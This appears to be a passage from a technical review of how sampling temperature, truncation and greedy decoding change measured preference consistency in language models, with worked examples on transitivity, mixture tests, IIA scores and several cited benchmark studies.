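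A low reflexivity score is harmless in itself, since either answer gives the investor the same portfolio, but it shows how strongly an option's letter or position can affect the choice when the options are otherwise identical. All the open-weight models except Gemma 4 31B leaned towards the first option. Llama 3.1 70B had a low completeness score because it gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than the labels. One possible reason is that some models begin with formatting marks, such as an asterisk for bold text.

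Buchanan and Foster estimated the IIA scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models from repeated answers, so sampling error also tends to lower those scores. The formula uses the absolute value of the shift, so errors in either direction count as violations. If the true odds were even and did not change, estimating each log-odds from twenty answers would still produce an average index of about 0.75. The open-weight models' logits and the first-token probabilities that Google returns contain no sampling error.

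Transitivity is high for every model except Claude Haiku 4.5, which scores 0.857. The paper's text gives the lowest score as 0.957, which leaves out Haiku. Transitivity scores computed from exact probabilities would not depend on temperature, but Haiku's score comes from sampled answers and may understate how consistent its underlying probabilities are.

Training can improve the indices without shrinking the logits. Buchanan and Foster's nearly risk-neutral copy of Llama 3.1 8B has a scale about 25 times the original's, yet its reflexivity rose from 0.836 to 0.994 and its IIA score from 0.920 to 0.948. Although the IIA score rose only slightly, the shift fell from 4.1 points of return to about 0.1 under the same conversion.

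### Cycles in sampled answers

The invariance proof applies to exact probabilities. When a researcher estimates these probabilities from sampled answers, temperature changes how often a violation appears by chance. The clearest example is a *cycle*, in which the recorded choices are a over b, b over c and c over a.

Consider a perfectly transitive Bradley–Terry chooser that picks a over b 60% of the time and b over c 60% of the time. Each pair has odds of 1.5 to 1, so the odds of a over c are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69.2%. If the researcher asks about each pair once, a cycle can run in either direction:

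- a over b, b over c and c over a: 0.600 × 0.600 × 0.308 = 0.111
- b over a, c over b and a over c: 0.400 × 0.400 × 0.692 = 0.111

The two possible cycles together make up 22.2% of triples. At a temperature of 0.5, the split becomes 69.2/30.8 for adjacent pairs and 83.5/16.5 for the outer pair, and cycles fall to 15.8%. The last column of the table gives the results when the researcher instead asks about each pair 21 times and records the majority answer.

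| Temperature | Cycles, one answer per pair | Cycles, majority of 21 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.2% | 16.5% |
| 1 | 22.2% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 0.1% |
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |

The utilities rank the options in the same order in every row. A chooser that flips a coin for each pair produces cycles in 25% of triples, so at temperature 2 a single answer per pair hardly distinguishes a chooser with these utilities from a random one. A raw cycle count should therefore be compared with the count a transitive model would produce at the same temperature and with the same number of answers.

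### Mixtures of transitive rankings

A chooser's answers can also vary because it holds several rankings and uses a different one each time. Psychologists developed this idea while arguing over whether people have intransitive preferences. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered the data from Amos Tversky's 1969 paper on intransitive choices and argued that there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitivity.

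If a model draws one complete ranking for each answer, its shares must satisfy

p(ab) + p(bc) − p(ac) ≤ 1

for every three options in every order. To see why, take a single ranking and write 1 for each comparison that agrees with it and 0 for each that does not. If a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c, and the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In any other ranking at most one of the first two terms is 1, so the sum cannot exceed 1. The observed shares are averages over rankings, and an average of numbers no larger than 1 is itself no larger than 1.

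This test adds and subtracts shares, so temperature can change its result. The table gives the sum for two sets of shares at temperature 1. The majority choices are transitive in the first set and form a cycle in the second.

| Temperature | Shares of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.55 | Shares of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 (pass) | 0.65 (pass) |
| 1 | 0.85 (pass) | 0.80 (pass) |
| 0.5 | 1.09 (fail) | 1.08 (fail) |
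| 0.25 | 1.24 (fail) | 1.51 (fail) |
| Greedy | 1.00 (pass) | 2.00 (fail) |

The first chooser ranks a above b above c at every temperature, yet fails the test at positive temperatures below about 0.64. Lowering the temperature raises the two 70% shares towards 100% faster than the 55% share. Under greedy decoding, all three reach 100% and the chooser passes again. The second chooser has no consistent majority ranking but passes at temperature 1 because a mixture of rankings can produce its choice shares.

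At a high enough temperature, any model with finite logits passes the mixture test, because every split approaches 50/50, which an even mixture of all rankings produces. Under greedy decoding, the mixture test and weak stochastic transitivity always agree if no pair is exactly tied. They can disagree at temperatures in between.

### Moral values: three tests on exact probabilities

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a model two short descriptions of wrongdoing, and the model must answer "1" or "2" to say which is worse. Each description violates one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. In one, a student copies a classmate's exam answers; in another, a boy throws rocks at cows. The researchers arranged the descriptions in six blocks of decreasing severity. Each block has 21 pairs,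 one for every combination of two principles, and the model sees each pair in both orders.

They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026, all without reasoning. Instead of sampling answers, they read the probabilities of the first token at temperature 1 and rescaled those of "1" and "2" to sum to one. This gave 60 choice sets: five models, six blocks and two orders. Wasson and colleagues applied three tests to each set:

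- Weak stochastic transitivity, which requires a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair. 36 of the 60 sets passed.
- A stricter version in which the model follows the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. Eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.
- The mixture test. With seven options, the inequality for three options is necessary but not sufficient, so the researchers checked by computer whether some mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduces all 21 shares. Thirteen sets passed.

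Each share comes from one prompt and two tokens, so the invariance proof applies and the count of 36 would be the same at any temperature. The other two counts would change. At a temperature of 0.5, a 75/25 split becomes 90/10, so any ranking that the model follows at least 75% of the time at temperature 1 would pass the 90% test. All 36 sets would pass at a low enough temperature, barring exact ties, and none would pass at a high enough one. The mixture count would rise to 60 at very high temperatures and be 36 under greedy decoding.

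The comparison between models depends on decoding settings in the same way. DeepSeek V3.2 passed the weak test in nine of its 12 sets and the 90% test in none, while GPT-5.2 passed the weak test in ten and the 90% test in six. Wasson and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek often follows a single order, but weakly. That is true of its probabilities at temperature 1, but it doesn't show that moral differences matter less to DeepSeek, because a smaller scale parameter would produce the same result.

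The paper's most robust finding is that reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking or the list of violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In Grok's fourth block, physical care went from the worst violation to the second least bad. Temperature could not have caused or prevented these changes, because it preserves the majority choice in each prompt.

Averaging each model's 12 sets removed the instability. Four of the five models then passed both the weak test and the mixture test, with nearly identical rankings. Averaging can turn a fail on the mixture test into a pass, but never a pass into a fail, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. It can change the weak test result in either direction. The averaged results also depend on temperature, which rescales each of the 12 shares separately before averaging.

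### Gambles and mixed rankings: tests on sampled answers

An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), sampled answers from ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, models from 2023 and 2024. The gambles came from studies of human choice, including Tversky's. A typical pair offers a 7/24 chance of 5.00 or an 8/24 chance of 4.75. Each model compared every pair within five sets of five gambles, in both listing orders and six number formats, with ten random seeds. This gave 60,000 one-token answers in total, or 20 per model for each pair in each format after combining the orders.

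For each model, gamble set and format, Song and colleagues calculated two *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor compares how well two statistical models predict the data, here one that requires transitivity and one that does not. They treated a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity and one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors fell below 0.316, ten for the mixture model and one for weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from model versions that Meta had tuned for chat or instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

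The paper gives no temperature or truncation setting, and both could affect these conclusions. With five options, according to Song and colleagues, about 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy weak transitivity and 5% satisfy the mixture model. If all sets are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factors cannot exceed about 8 and 20, respectively. High temperatures make the splits nearly even, which strongly favours the mixture model. The evidence on weak transitivity becomes inconclusive, because each sampled share falls above or below 50% by chance. Low temperatures push the weak-transitivity factor towards 8 if the majority choices form a ranking and towards zero if they form a cycle.

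The untuned versions' choices consistently favoured the mixture model. These versions may have drawn on several rankings, but splits close to 50/50 would have the same effect. The random seed was also reset before every question. If the sampler used the same random numbers for each pair, the errors would not be independent across pairs, although a standard analysis assumes they are.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ask in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* whether several rankings can explain the violations that a single ranking cannot. They tested seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B, on four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings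 and both orders, and every model ran at the default temperature in its configuration. Some models reasoned before answering.

Chawla and colleagues measure violations by size. They order the items by average share of wins, take every triple in that order and calculate

deficit = larger of p(ab) and p(bc), minus p(ac), or zero if that is negative

Their statistic is the average deficit over all triples. Whether an exact deficit is positive does not depend on temperature for a triple with p(ab) and p(bc) at least one half, but its size does:

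| Temperature | Deficit for shares of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.70 | Deficit for shares of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 |

At low temperatures, the deficit disappears for the first triple, which violates only strong transitivity, but grows for the second, which also violates weak transitivity. The average deficit over thousands of triples could therefore rise or fall with temperature, and comparing models with different default temperatures mixes the sampler's effect with the model's.

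To test whether chance could explain the deficits, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts each split from the difference between two items' average win shares, then generated 1,000 artificial data sets from it. The observed deficits exceeded the artificial ones for nearly every model and task. They remained significantly larger when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately, but the median excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

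These results are evidence against a model with a single set of utilities and the same noise on every option. They do not rule out the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which gives each option its own variance and so can violate strong transitivity. Letter bias could also explain the results. The published procedure picks two random letters for each pair and keeps them attached to the same items in every wording and order, so a preference for one letter would not cancel out. The researchers did not repeat the test with fixed letters.

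The paper's explanation is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each with its own ranking and an added chance of answering at random. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, out of a maximum of five. In the city task, two of DeepSeek-R1's fitted rankings placed Denver third by population, while its main ranking placed it 41st. The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had only one ranking even though the deficits were significant there too, so multiple rankings cannot be the whole explanation.

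Chawla and colleagues did not vary the temperature. For models that answer at once, a moderate change would probably not alter the finding that violations exist, though the test might miss small deficits. The estimated number of rankings is more likely to change, because the fit uses the sizes of the splits. For models that reason first, temperature also changes the reasoning and could alter either result.

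### How truncation changes each statistic

Truncation pushes lopsided splits to 100/0 and leaves the others unchanged. In a two-option choice with no stray tokens, it never moves a share across 50%, so weak transitivity, monotonicity and the transitivity index don't change. It can remove violations of strong transitivity but can't create them. Suppose the shares are 97% for a over b, 60% for b over c and 92% for a over c. This violates strong transitivity because 92% is less than 97%, but top-p at 0.9 raises both shares to 100% and removes the violation.

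Truncation can change the result of the mixture test in either direction. Three shares pass if the sum of the first two, minus the third, is at most 1. Shares of 0.92, 0.80 and 0.75 give 0.97 and pass, but top-p at 0.9 raises the first share to 1, and the new result of 1.05 fails. Shares of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.93 give 1.01 and fail, but the same truncation raises all three to 1, and they pass. Top-p at 0.8 also makes the 90% test easier to pass, because every share of 80% or more becomes 100%.

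Truncation affects the IIA index most severely. Suppose the split between two options is 91/9, and adding a third option that the model almost never chooses changes it to 88/12. The log-odds shift by 0.32, which gives an index of 0.84. With top-p at 0.9, the first split becomes 100/0 while the second stays at 88/12, so the shift is infinite and the index falls to 0. If both splits become 100/0, the index is undefined, although a researcher might record it as perfect.

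Truncation usually raises completeness, because it removes stray tokens. It also raises agreement between repeats and lowers entropy. If a model splits 92/8 between two options, two samples agree 85% of the time without truncation and 100% of the time with top-p at 0.9.

### Why greedy decoding flatters weak preferences

Greedy decoding combines several of these effects. Suppose a model's probabilities favour one option by 51 to 49 on every pair, and these slight leads form a consistent ranking. At temperature 1, two answers to the same question agree about half the time, and a single pass through the pairs contains many cycles. Under greedy decoding, the answers always agree, no cycles appear, and the model passes the 90% test on every pair. A model that favoured the same options by 99 to 1 would get the same scores under greedy decoding.

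Greedy decoding can still reveal inconsistency, because if the small logit differences between options form a cycle, the model repeats that cycle every time. But a model with no real preferences, only tiny random differences between logits, would still be transitive in 75% of triples, since six of the eight possible patterns of three comparisons are transitive. Larger sets are less likely to be transitive by chance. Wasson and colleagues note that only 0.24% of possible patterns over seven options are transitive.

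Position bias alone can produce a perfect coherence score. If a researcher always lists the options in the same order, a model that always answers "A" appears to rank them in that order, with no cycles and complete agreement between repeats. Presenting each pair in both orders exposes the problem, because the apparent ranking reverses when the order is reversed.

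## What experiments with varied settings found

Halving the temperature should double every log-odds, but several studies that changed the temperature report that preferences barely moved. In Sun and Zhang's diaper study and Foster's game experiments, choice splits did shift. These findings are compatible because most of the tests that found stability compared correlations, rankings or average scores, which can stay the same even when every utility gap doubles.

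### Correlations between fitted utilities

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues varied the temperature and the number of answers per prompt for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They fitted their Thurstone model for each setting and correlated the resulting mean utilities. The correlation between temperatures was above 0.99 for both models. Changing the number of answers had a larger effect, at least for GPT-4o, and the researchers conclude that sample size matters more than temperature when estimating preferences.

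They used the Pearson correlation:

r = cov(u, v) / (sd(u) × sd(v))

Here u and v are two sets of utilities for the same outcomes, cov is their covariance, and sd is the standard deviation. Suppose a change of temperature multiplies every utility by a positive number a, so v = a × u. The covariance and the denominator then both equal a times the variance of u, so r is 1 for any a. Spearman's correlation, which applies the same formula to ranks, is also 1.

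The table shows this for four outcomes with invented Bradley–Terry utilities.

| Outcome | Utility at temperature 1 | Utility at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 0 |
| x | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| y | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| z | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Both correlations between the two columns are exactly 1, but the model picks y over x in 67% of answers at temperature 1 and 80% at temperature 0.5. It picks z over w in 88% and 98% of answers, respectively. A correlation of 0.99 can therefore occur even when every utility difference doubles.

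Researchers can detect the doubling by plotting one set of utilities against the other and measuring the slope, which is 2 in this example. This fails if they have rescaled each set to a common spread, or if a Thurstone fit has absorbed the change into its separate variances.

The comparison with sample size has a related problem. Fitting the utilities to fewer answers adds random errors that differ from one outcome to the next, which lowers a correlation. Lowering the temperature mostly stretches all the gaps between utilities by a similar factor, which doesn't lower it. The measure Mazeika and colleagues used to compare the two effects can therefore detect the effect of sample size but largely cannot detect the effect of temperature.

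The ranking can also change between two fits whose correlation is 0.99. Suppose the true utilities of 500 outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each fit adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between two fits is then 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Near the middle of the distribution, there are about 200 outcomes per unit of utility, so an outcome's rank typically differs by nearly 30 places between the two fits. The correlation stays high because the best and worst outcomes are far apart.

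### Country preferences at six temperatures

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two countries "has better vibes", is more democratic, or ranks higher on one of four other traits. They were mainly interested in *deployment context*, the task in which the question appears. The model answered while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no surrounding task. It could write up to 768 tokens before choosing. The 15 countries made 105 pairs, and the researchers asked about each pair 20 times in both listing orders.

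The study tested temperature only on Llama 3.3 70B (2024), at six settings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The table shows how often each kind of change produced a statistically significant difference in that model's choices.

| What changed | Significant comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Wording of the question | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

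At the usual 5% threshold, seven or eight of 150 comparisons would be significant by chance, so the temperature figure is what we would expect if temperature had no effect on the quantity tested.

That quantity is not the size of the splits. Trhlik and colleagues used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which combines evidence from many pairs in three steps:

1. For each pair of countries, count how often the first country wins under each of the two settings.
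2. Subtract the number of wins expected if the setting made no difference.
3. Add these differences over all pairs and compare the total with its expected random variation.

The test adds signed differences, so increases and decreases can cancel. Suppose the first country wins 70% of answers in one pair and 30% in another. Halving the temperature of a one-token choice would change these shares to 84.5% and 15.5%, a rise and a fall of 14.5 points that add to zero. If the order of countries within each pair is unrelated to the model's preferences, as with alphabetical order, most of the effect of temperature cancels in this way. The result is evidence that temperature did not push choices consistently to one side, but the splits could have become more lopsided without the test detecting it.

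Trhlik and colleagues also kept only the trials in which the model chose the same country in both listing orders, about 80% of trials in their main experiment. This filter changes the splits. If a model prefers a country 70/30 in either order and the two answers are independent, it chooses that country both times in 49% of trials and the other country both times in 9%. The trials kept therefore split 84.5/15.5. Keeping only consistent answers squares the odds, as halving the temperature does for a one-token choice.

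Llama reasoned before choosing, so changing the temperature could also have changed its arguments and reversed some of its preferences. The number of significant results does not suggest a systematic reversal, but this evidence covers only one model and temperatures up to 1.

A second experiment by the same researchers shows how much a high rank correlation can hide, although it varied the context rather than the sampling settings. They fitted Thurstone utilities to 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and AI systems gaining computing power. In each of five contexts, every model compared all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order. The average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two contexts was 0.96.

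The researchers then fixed the utility of "no change" at zero and calculated exchange rates, the ratios of one outcome's utility to another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this variation is sampling error, since the highest and lowest of five noisy estimates would differ even if the true rate were constant. But rankings within categories also changed considerably. Among outcomes concerning human life, the correlation between two contexts fell as low as 0.42 for Qwen3 30B. The overall correlation stayed high because some outcomes, such as saving a life and owing money, stayed far apart in utility in every context.

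Multiplying the log-odds by a constant would leave the exchange rates the same, so it cannot correct for the effect of context.

### Value scores for eleven models

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether temperature changes how models rank against one another. Its benchmark has 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. Half concern sacred versus secular values, and half concern obedience versus emancipation (personal autonomy and equality). A model's score on each axis is the share of its answers that pick the secular or emancipative option.

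Eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Max and several Russian models, answered all the scenarios at temperature 0 and again at the temperature their vendor recommends. No model's score changed significantly with temperature on either axis. The two rankings of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.989 on the sacred–secular axis and 0.966 on the other. With eleven models, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers the correlation by 0.009, so the rankings differed by the equivalent of about one swap on the first axis and four on the second. Translating the scenarios into Russian changed the rankings more, with correlations of 0.791 and 0.901.

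The list of eleven effectively contains ten models, because Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical results at temperature 0 on every scenario that both answered. Didenko and colleagues also presented the two options in a fixed order. Where their software could identify the option that counted towards the score, that option came second in 129 of 141 scenarios. A model that favoured the second option would therefore score high at both temperatures, so differences in position bias between models could help keep the ranking stable. A pilot study found no substantial order effect, but its records omit the sample size and the models tested.

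Average scores are a poor measure of how temperature affects preference strength. Suppose a model picks the secular option 90% of the time in 60 scenarios and 10% of the time in 40 others. Its score at temperature 1 is

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.58

Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the secular option in the first group and never in the second, so its score is 0.60. The score changes by two points, while the magnitude of the log-odds in every scenario rises from 2.2 to infinity.

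The researchers' significance test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, has a similar limit. It ranks the changes in individual scenarios by size and compares the rises with the falls. Lowering the temperature raises the secular option's share in scenarios where it already leads and lowers it where it trails. If the two kinds of scenario are about equally common, the test will find no difference, however large the changes.

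The average can still move when a model favors the same side in most scenarios. Didenko and colleagues cite a warning about this by Miller (2024), who gives an example in which switching from temperature 1 to temperature 0 raises an expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. These numbers arise, for instance, if a model's probability of giving the counted answer varies from 0 to 1 across items, and each value is common in proportion to its size. The average probability is then 2/3, but the probability exceeds one half on 3/4 of the items, and greedy decoding counts each of those as 1.

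Didenko and colleagues found no significant shift of this kind. One possible reason is that the models' answers were already very lopsided in most scenarios, so greedy decoding would have changed the splits little. Their results at temperature 0 alone can't confirm this, because greedy decoding makes answers nearly unanimous whatever the underlying probabilities. At that setting, the median model repeated its answer about 99.5% of the time and the least consistent, Sonar Pro, 91.7% of the time, so temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers from a commercial service.

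Didenko and colleagues found that asking models to judge someone else's behaviour, rather than act on a user's behalf, raised the average score by 22 percentage points, though model rankings still agreed across roles more than chance would predict. They conclude that their benchmark supports claims about which models score highest and lowest, but that a score means little without a description of the scenarios used.

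### Probabilities that a model writes out

In the studies described so far, researchers inferred probabilities from repeated choices. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, instead asked models to state the probabilities directly. A prompt described a traveller and a departure airport, listed 300 American airports, and asked for the probability that the traveller would fly to each one. The model replied with a list of airports and numbers.

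Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B at a temperature of 0.2. To test the effect of temperature, they used ten values from 0.1 to 1.0 in six settings, which combined three departure airports with two traveller descriptions. They collected ten replies at each temperature in each setting, 600 in total. The table gives averages over the six settings. The last column shows the overlap between lists of the five most likely destinations, calculated as the number of airports on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

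| Temperature | Largest probability | Total for the top five | Destinations named | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.176 | 57% | 30.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.164 | 54% | 33.2 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.169 | 54% | 36.7 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.165 | 52% | 41.3 | 0.77 |
| 1.0 | 0.149 | 49% | 41.8 | 0.81 |

Higher temperatures spread the probability more widely. In all six settings, entropy rose and the total probability of the top five destinations fell, both by statistically significant amounts. The most likely destinations also became less consistent. Two lists of five airports that differ by one have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. If lists never differed by more than one airport, an average overlap of 0.93 would mean about a fifth of comparisons differed, and 0.81 would mean more than half did.

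Unlike a correlation, these measures can detect a change in preference strength, and they show only a small one. If the written probabilities followed the softmax rule, a destination 1.5 times as likely as another at temperature 1 would be about 58 times as likely at temperature 0.1 (1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7). But the largest probability rose by less than a fifth over that range.

The softmax rule does not apply to the written numbers because temperature acts on the tokens that spell them, not on the log-odds they state. When a model is about to write "0.15", a higher temperature makes it more likely to write "0.12" or "0.20" instead, or to name a different airport. Averaging ten replies that name different airports also produces a wider spread than most of the individual replies have, so some of the widening may come from disagreement between replies.

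Most of the spread remained without random sampling. For trips from Indianapolis, the combined replies named 32 destinations at a temperature of 0.2 and 27 under greedy decoding. Temperature therefore affects preference strength much less when a model reports that strength in numbers than when a researcher infers it from one-token choices.

### Price sensitivity in hotel bookings

Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, estimated preference strength directly. He gave 28 models the task of booking hotel rooms in New York, with prices, star ratings, review scores and other details for two or three hotels at a time. The main analysis covers 1,800 choices between two hotels, each presented in both orders. For each model, he fitted a logistic regression:

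log-odds of A over B = c + β × (ln price of A − ln price of B) + terms for the other attributes

The constant c captures any preference for the first option on the list. The price coefficient β is negative for a model that prefers cheaper rooms, and a more negative value means a stronger response. Among the models that clearly responded to price, the estimates ranged from −7.02 for GPT-5.4 to −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. When one of two otherwise identical hotels costs twice as much as the other, the formula predicts that GPT-5.4 will book the cheaper one about 99% of the time and Qwen about 57%, ignoring position.

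Kireyev used greedy decoding for all the main results, so these coefficients do not measure randomness from sampling. If the greedy answers followed the formula exactly, the estimated coefficients would grow without limit. They are finite because the model's choices depart from the formula, for example by responding to a combination of attributes that the formula omits. A coefficient of −7.02 therefore reflects both how strongly price affects GPT-5.4's choices and how closely those choices follow the formula.

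This changes what one should expect from sampling at a higher temperature. Suppose a model's logit gap equals the formula's prediction plus an unexplained part that varies from one task to the next, with a logistic distribution of scale s. Under greedy decoding, the coefficients are proportional to 1/s. Sampling adds a second, independent source of variation with scale T. The variances add, so the coefficients become roughly proportional to

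1 / √(s² + T²)

The table shows how much of the greedy coefficient would remain for three amounts of unexplained variation.

| Unexplained variation s, in logits | Remaining at T = 0.5 | Remaining at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 45% |
| 1 | 89% | 71% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% |

The coefficient falls by more than half at temperature 1 if a model's logits follow the formula closely, but barely changes if they scatter widely. A regression across many tasks can therefore produce similar coefficients at two temperatures even though the log-odds on each prompt have changed in proportion to 1/T.

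Ratios of coefficients again stay the same, and Kireyev uses one to calculate what each model would pay for an extra point of review score on a room costing $250:

willingness to pay = (review coefficient / size of the price coefficient) × $250

The result was $107 for GPT-5.4 and $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. It was unrelated to how strongly a model responded to attributes overall, with a correlation of −0.09. Kireyev retested some of the models with sampled answers and reports that the price and quality results held. The algebra predicts this for the ratios and signs. The dollar amounts changed with the prompt format, although the models stayed in the same order.

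Sampling can also reveal a preference that greedy decoding hides. Suppose a model adds 2 logits to whichever hotel is listed first and 1 logit to the better hotel. Under greedy decoding, it always books the first hotel, so swapping the order doesn't show that it prefers the better one. At temperature 1, it picks the better hotel 95% of the time when that hotel is listed first and 27% when it is listed second. These rates average 61%, and their log-odds, 3 and −1, average 1, which is the true preference for the better hotel.

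Five of Kireyev's models were in this position. Llama 3.2 1B booked the first hotel every time, and Mistral 7B, Qwen3 0.6B and two 8B versions of Llama 3 did so in at least 88% of tasks. Sampling did not reveal usable preferences in any of them, so greedy decoding had probably obscured very little. The models either kept favoring the first hotel or made noisy choices that had little relation to the hotels' attributes.

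### Lopsided splits and small samples

Even a study that measures the splits directly can miss the effect of temperature, partly because temperature can change a very lopsided split only slightly. The table shows what happens when a researcher asks about a pair 20 times at temperature 1 and 20 times at 0.5.

| Split at T = 1 | Split at T = 0.5 | Chance of 20 identical answers at T = 1 | Chance at T = 0.5 |
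|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 84.5/15.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 90/10 | 98.8/1.2 | 12% | 78% |
| 99/1 | 99.99/0.01 | 82% | 99.8% |
| 99.9/0.1 | over 99.99/0.01 | 98% | almost 100% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the log-odds for the 99/1 pair from 4.6 to 9.2, but most experiments that sample twenty answers would record twenty identical ones at either temperature. At a temperature of 2, even a 99.9/0.1 split becomes 97/3, and about half of such experiments would record at least one minority answer.

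Mazeika and colleagues report that preference cycles had a probability below 1% in the largest models they tested. If three options are equally spaced on a Bradley–Terry scale, cycles are that rare only when the model picks the higher option in each neighbouring pair at least about 93% of the time. The outcomes in the study were not equally spaced, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the answers for many pairs were nearly unanimous at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature would hardly have changed those answers.

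For closer pairs, the difficulty is sampling error. Suppose a pair's true split is 70/30 at temperature 1 and 84.5/15.5 at 0.5. With 20 answers at each setting, a standard test has only about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 130 answers at each setting. A study that tests each pair separately with 20 answers per setting will therefore usually report no effect, even though the log-odds have doubled.

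Pooling the pairs solves this problem if the researcher counts the answers so that the changes don't cancel. Ten such pairs with twenty answers each give 200 answers per setting. If the researcher counts how often the model picks the leading option in each pair, the share rises from 70% to 84.5%, and the test detects the change more than 90% of the time. If the researcher counts the first-named option instead, and that option leads in five pairs and trails in the other five, the expected share is 50% at both temperatures. The researcher should use a separate set of answers to decide which option leads, because choosing the leader from the same data would exaggerate its share.

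Scale estimates similarly pool choices from many pairs. Buchanan and Foster's regression for sampled answers and Helzner's sensitivity parameter each produce one number that should double when the temperature halves. A study that reports this number at each temperature, along with the correlation between the fitted utilities, can distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in how strongly its answers express them.

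## Whether any setting gives the model's own choice distribution

A researcher who measures preference strength at several temperatures still has to say which temperature describes the model. Many researchers treat temperature 1 without truncation as the model's own, or *native*, setting and every other setting as a distortion. "Native" can mean at least three things:

- In the *computational* sense, the native distribution is the one that the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) produce before anyone rescales or truncates it.
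- In the *training* sense, it is the set of probabilities that the training process scored and adjusted.
- In the *deployment* sense, it is the share of each answer that people get when they use the model as its developer offers it.

For a purely pretrained model that its developer offers at temperature 1 without truncation, the three coincide. For most assistants they do not.

### The case for temperature 1

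The argument for temperature 1 has three premises:

1. At temperature 1 without truncation, the sampler draws from the softmax of the logits and changes nothing.
2. Pretraining fits those same probabilities to text.
3. The shares of repeated answers approach those probabilities as the number of answers grows.

If all three hold, a choice split at temperature 1 estimates probabilities that belong to the model and not to the sampler.

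Researchers justify using temperature 1 in different ways. Buchanan and Foster keep the temperature at 1 because this "preserves the native logit scale". Sun and Zhang use it because their proof requires what they call unbiased sampling. *How AI Systems Think About Education*, which tested GPT-5.1 in December 2025, relies on 1.0 being the default. Mistral's developer documentation page *Temperature* equates temperature 1 with the original distribution. *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products*, a blog post that one of Foster's co-authors wrote with the chatbot Grok, goes further and calls a temperature of zero an intervention.

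The first premise is true by definition, since dividing by 1 leaves every logit unchanged, and the third follows from the law of large numbers. But "unbiased" here only means that the samples follow the computed probabilities, which would be true even if those probabilities had nothing to do with preferences. The argument therefore depends mainly on what pretraining does.

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of existing texts, and the training process adjusts the weights to reduce the log loss. Suppose a share q of the texts with a certain beginning continue with "A" and the rest with "B". If the model gives "A" a probability of p, the average loss is

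L(p) = −q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

The derivative of the loss, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only when p = q. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Training computes this loss from undivided logits, which is equivalent to using temperature 1. If q is 0.70 and the model has learned it exactly, the loss is 0.611. The same logits would give 0.677 at temperature 0.5 and 0.631 at temperature 2.

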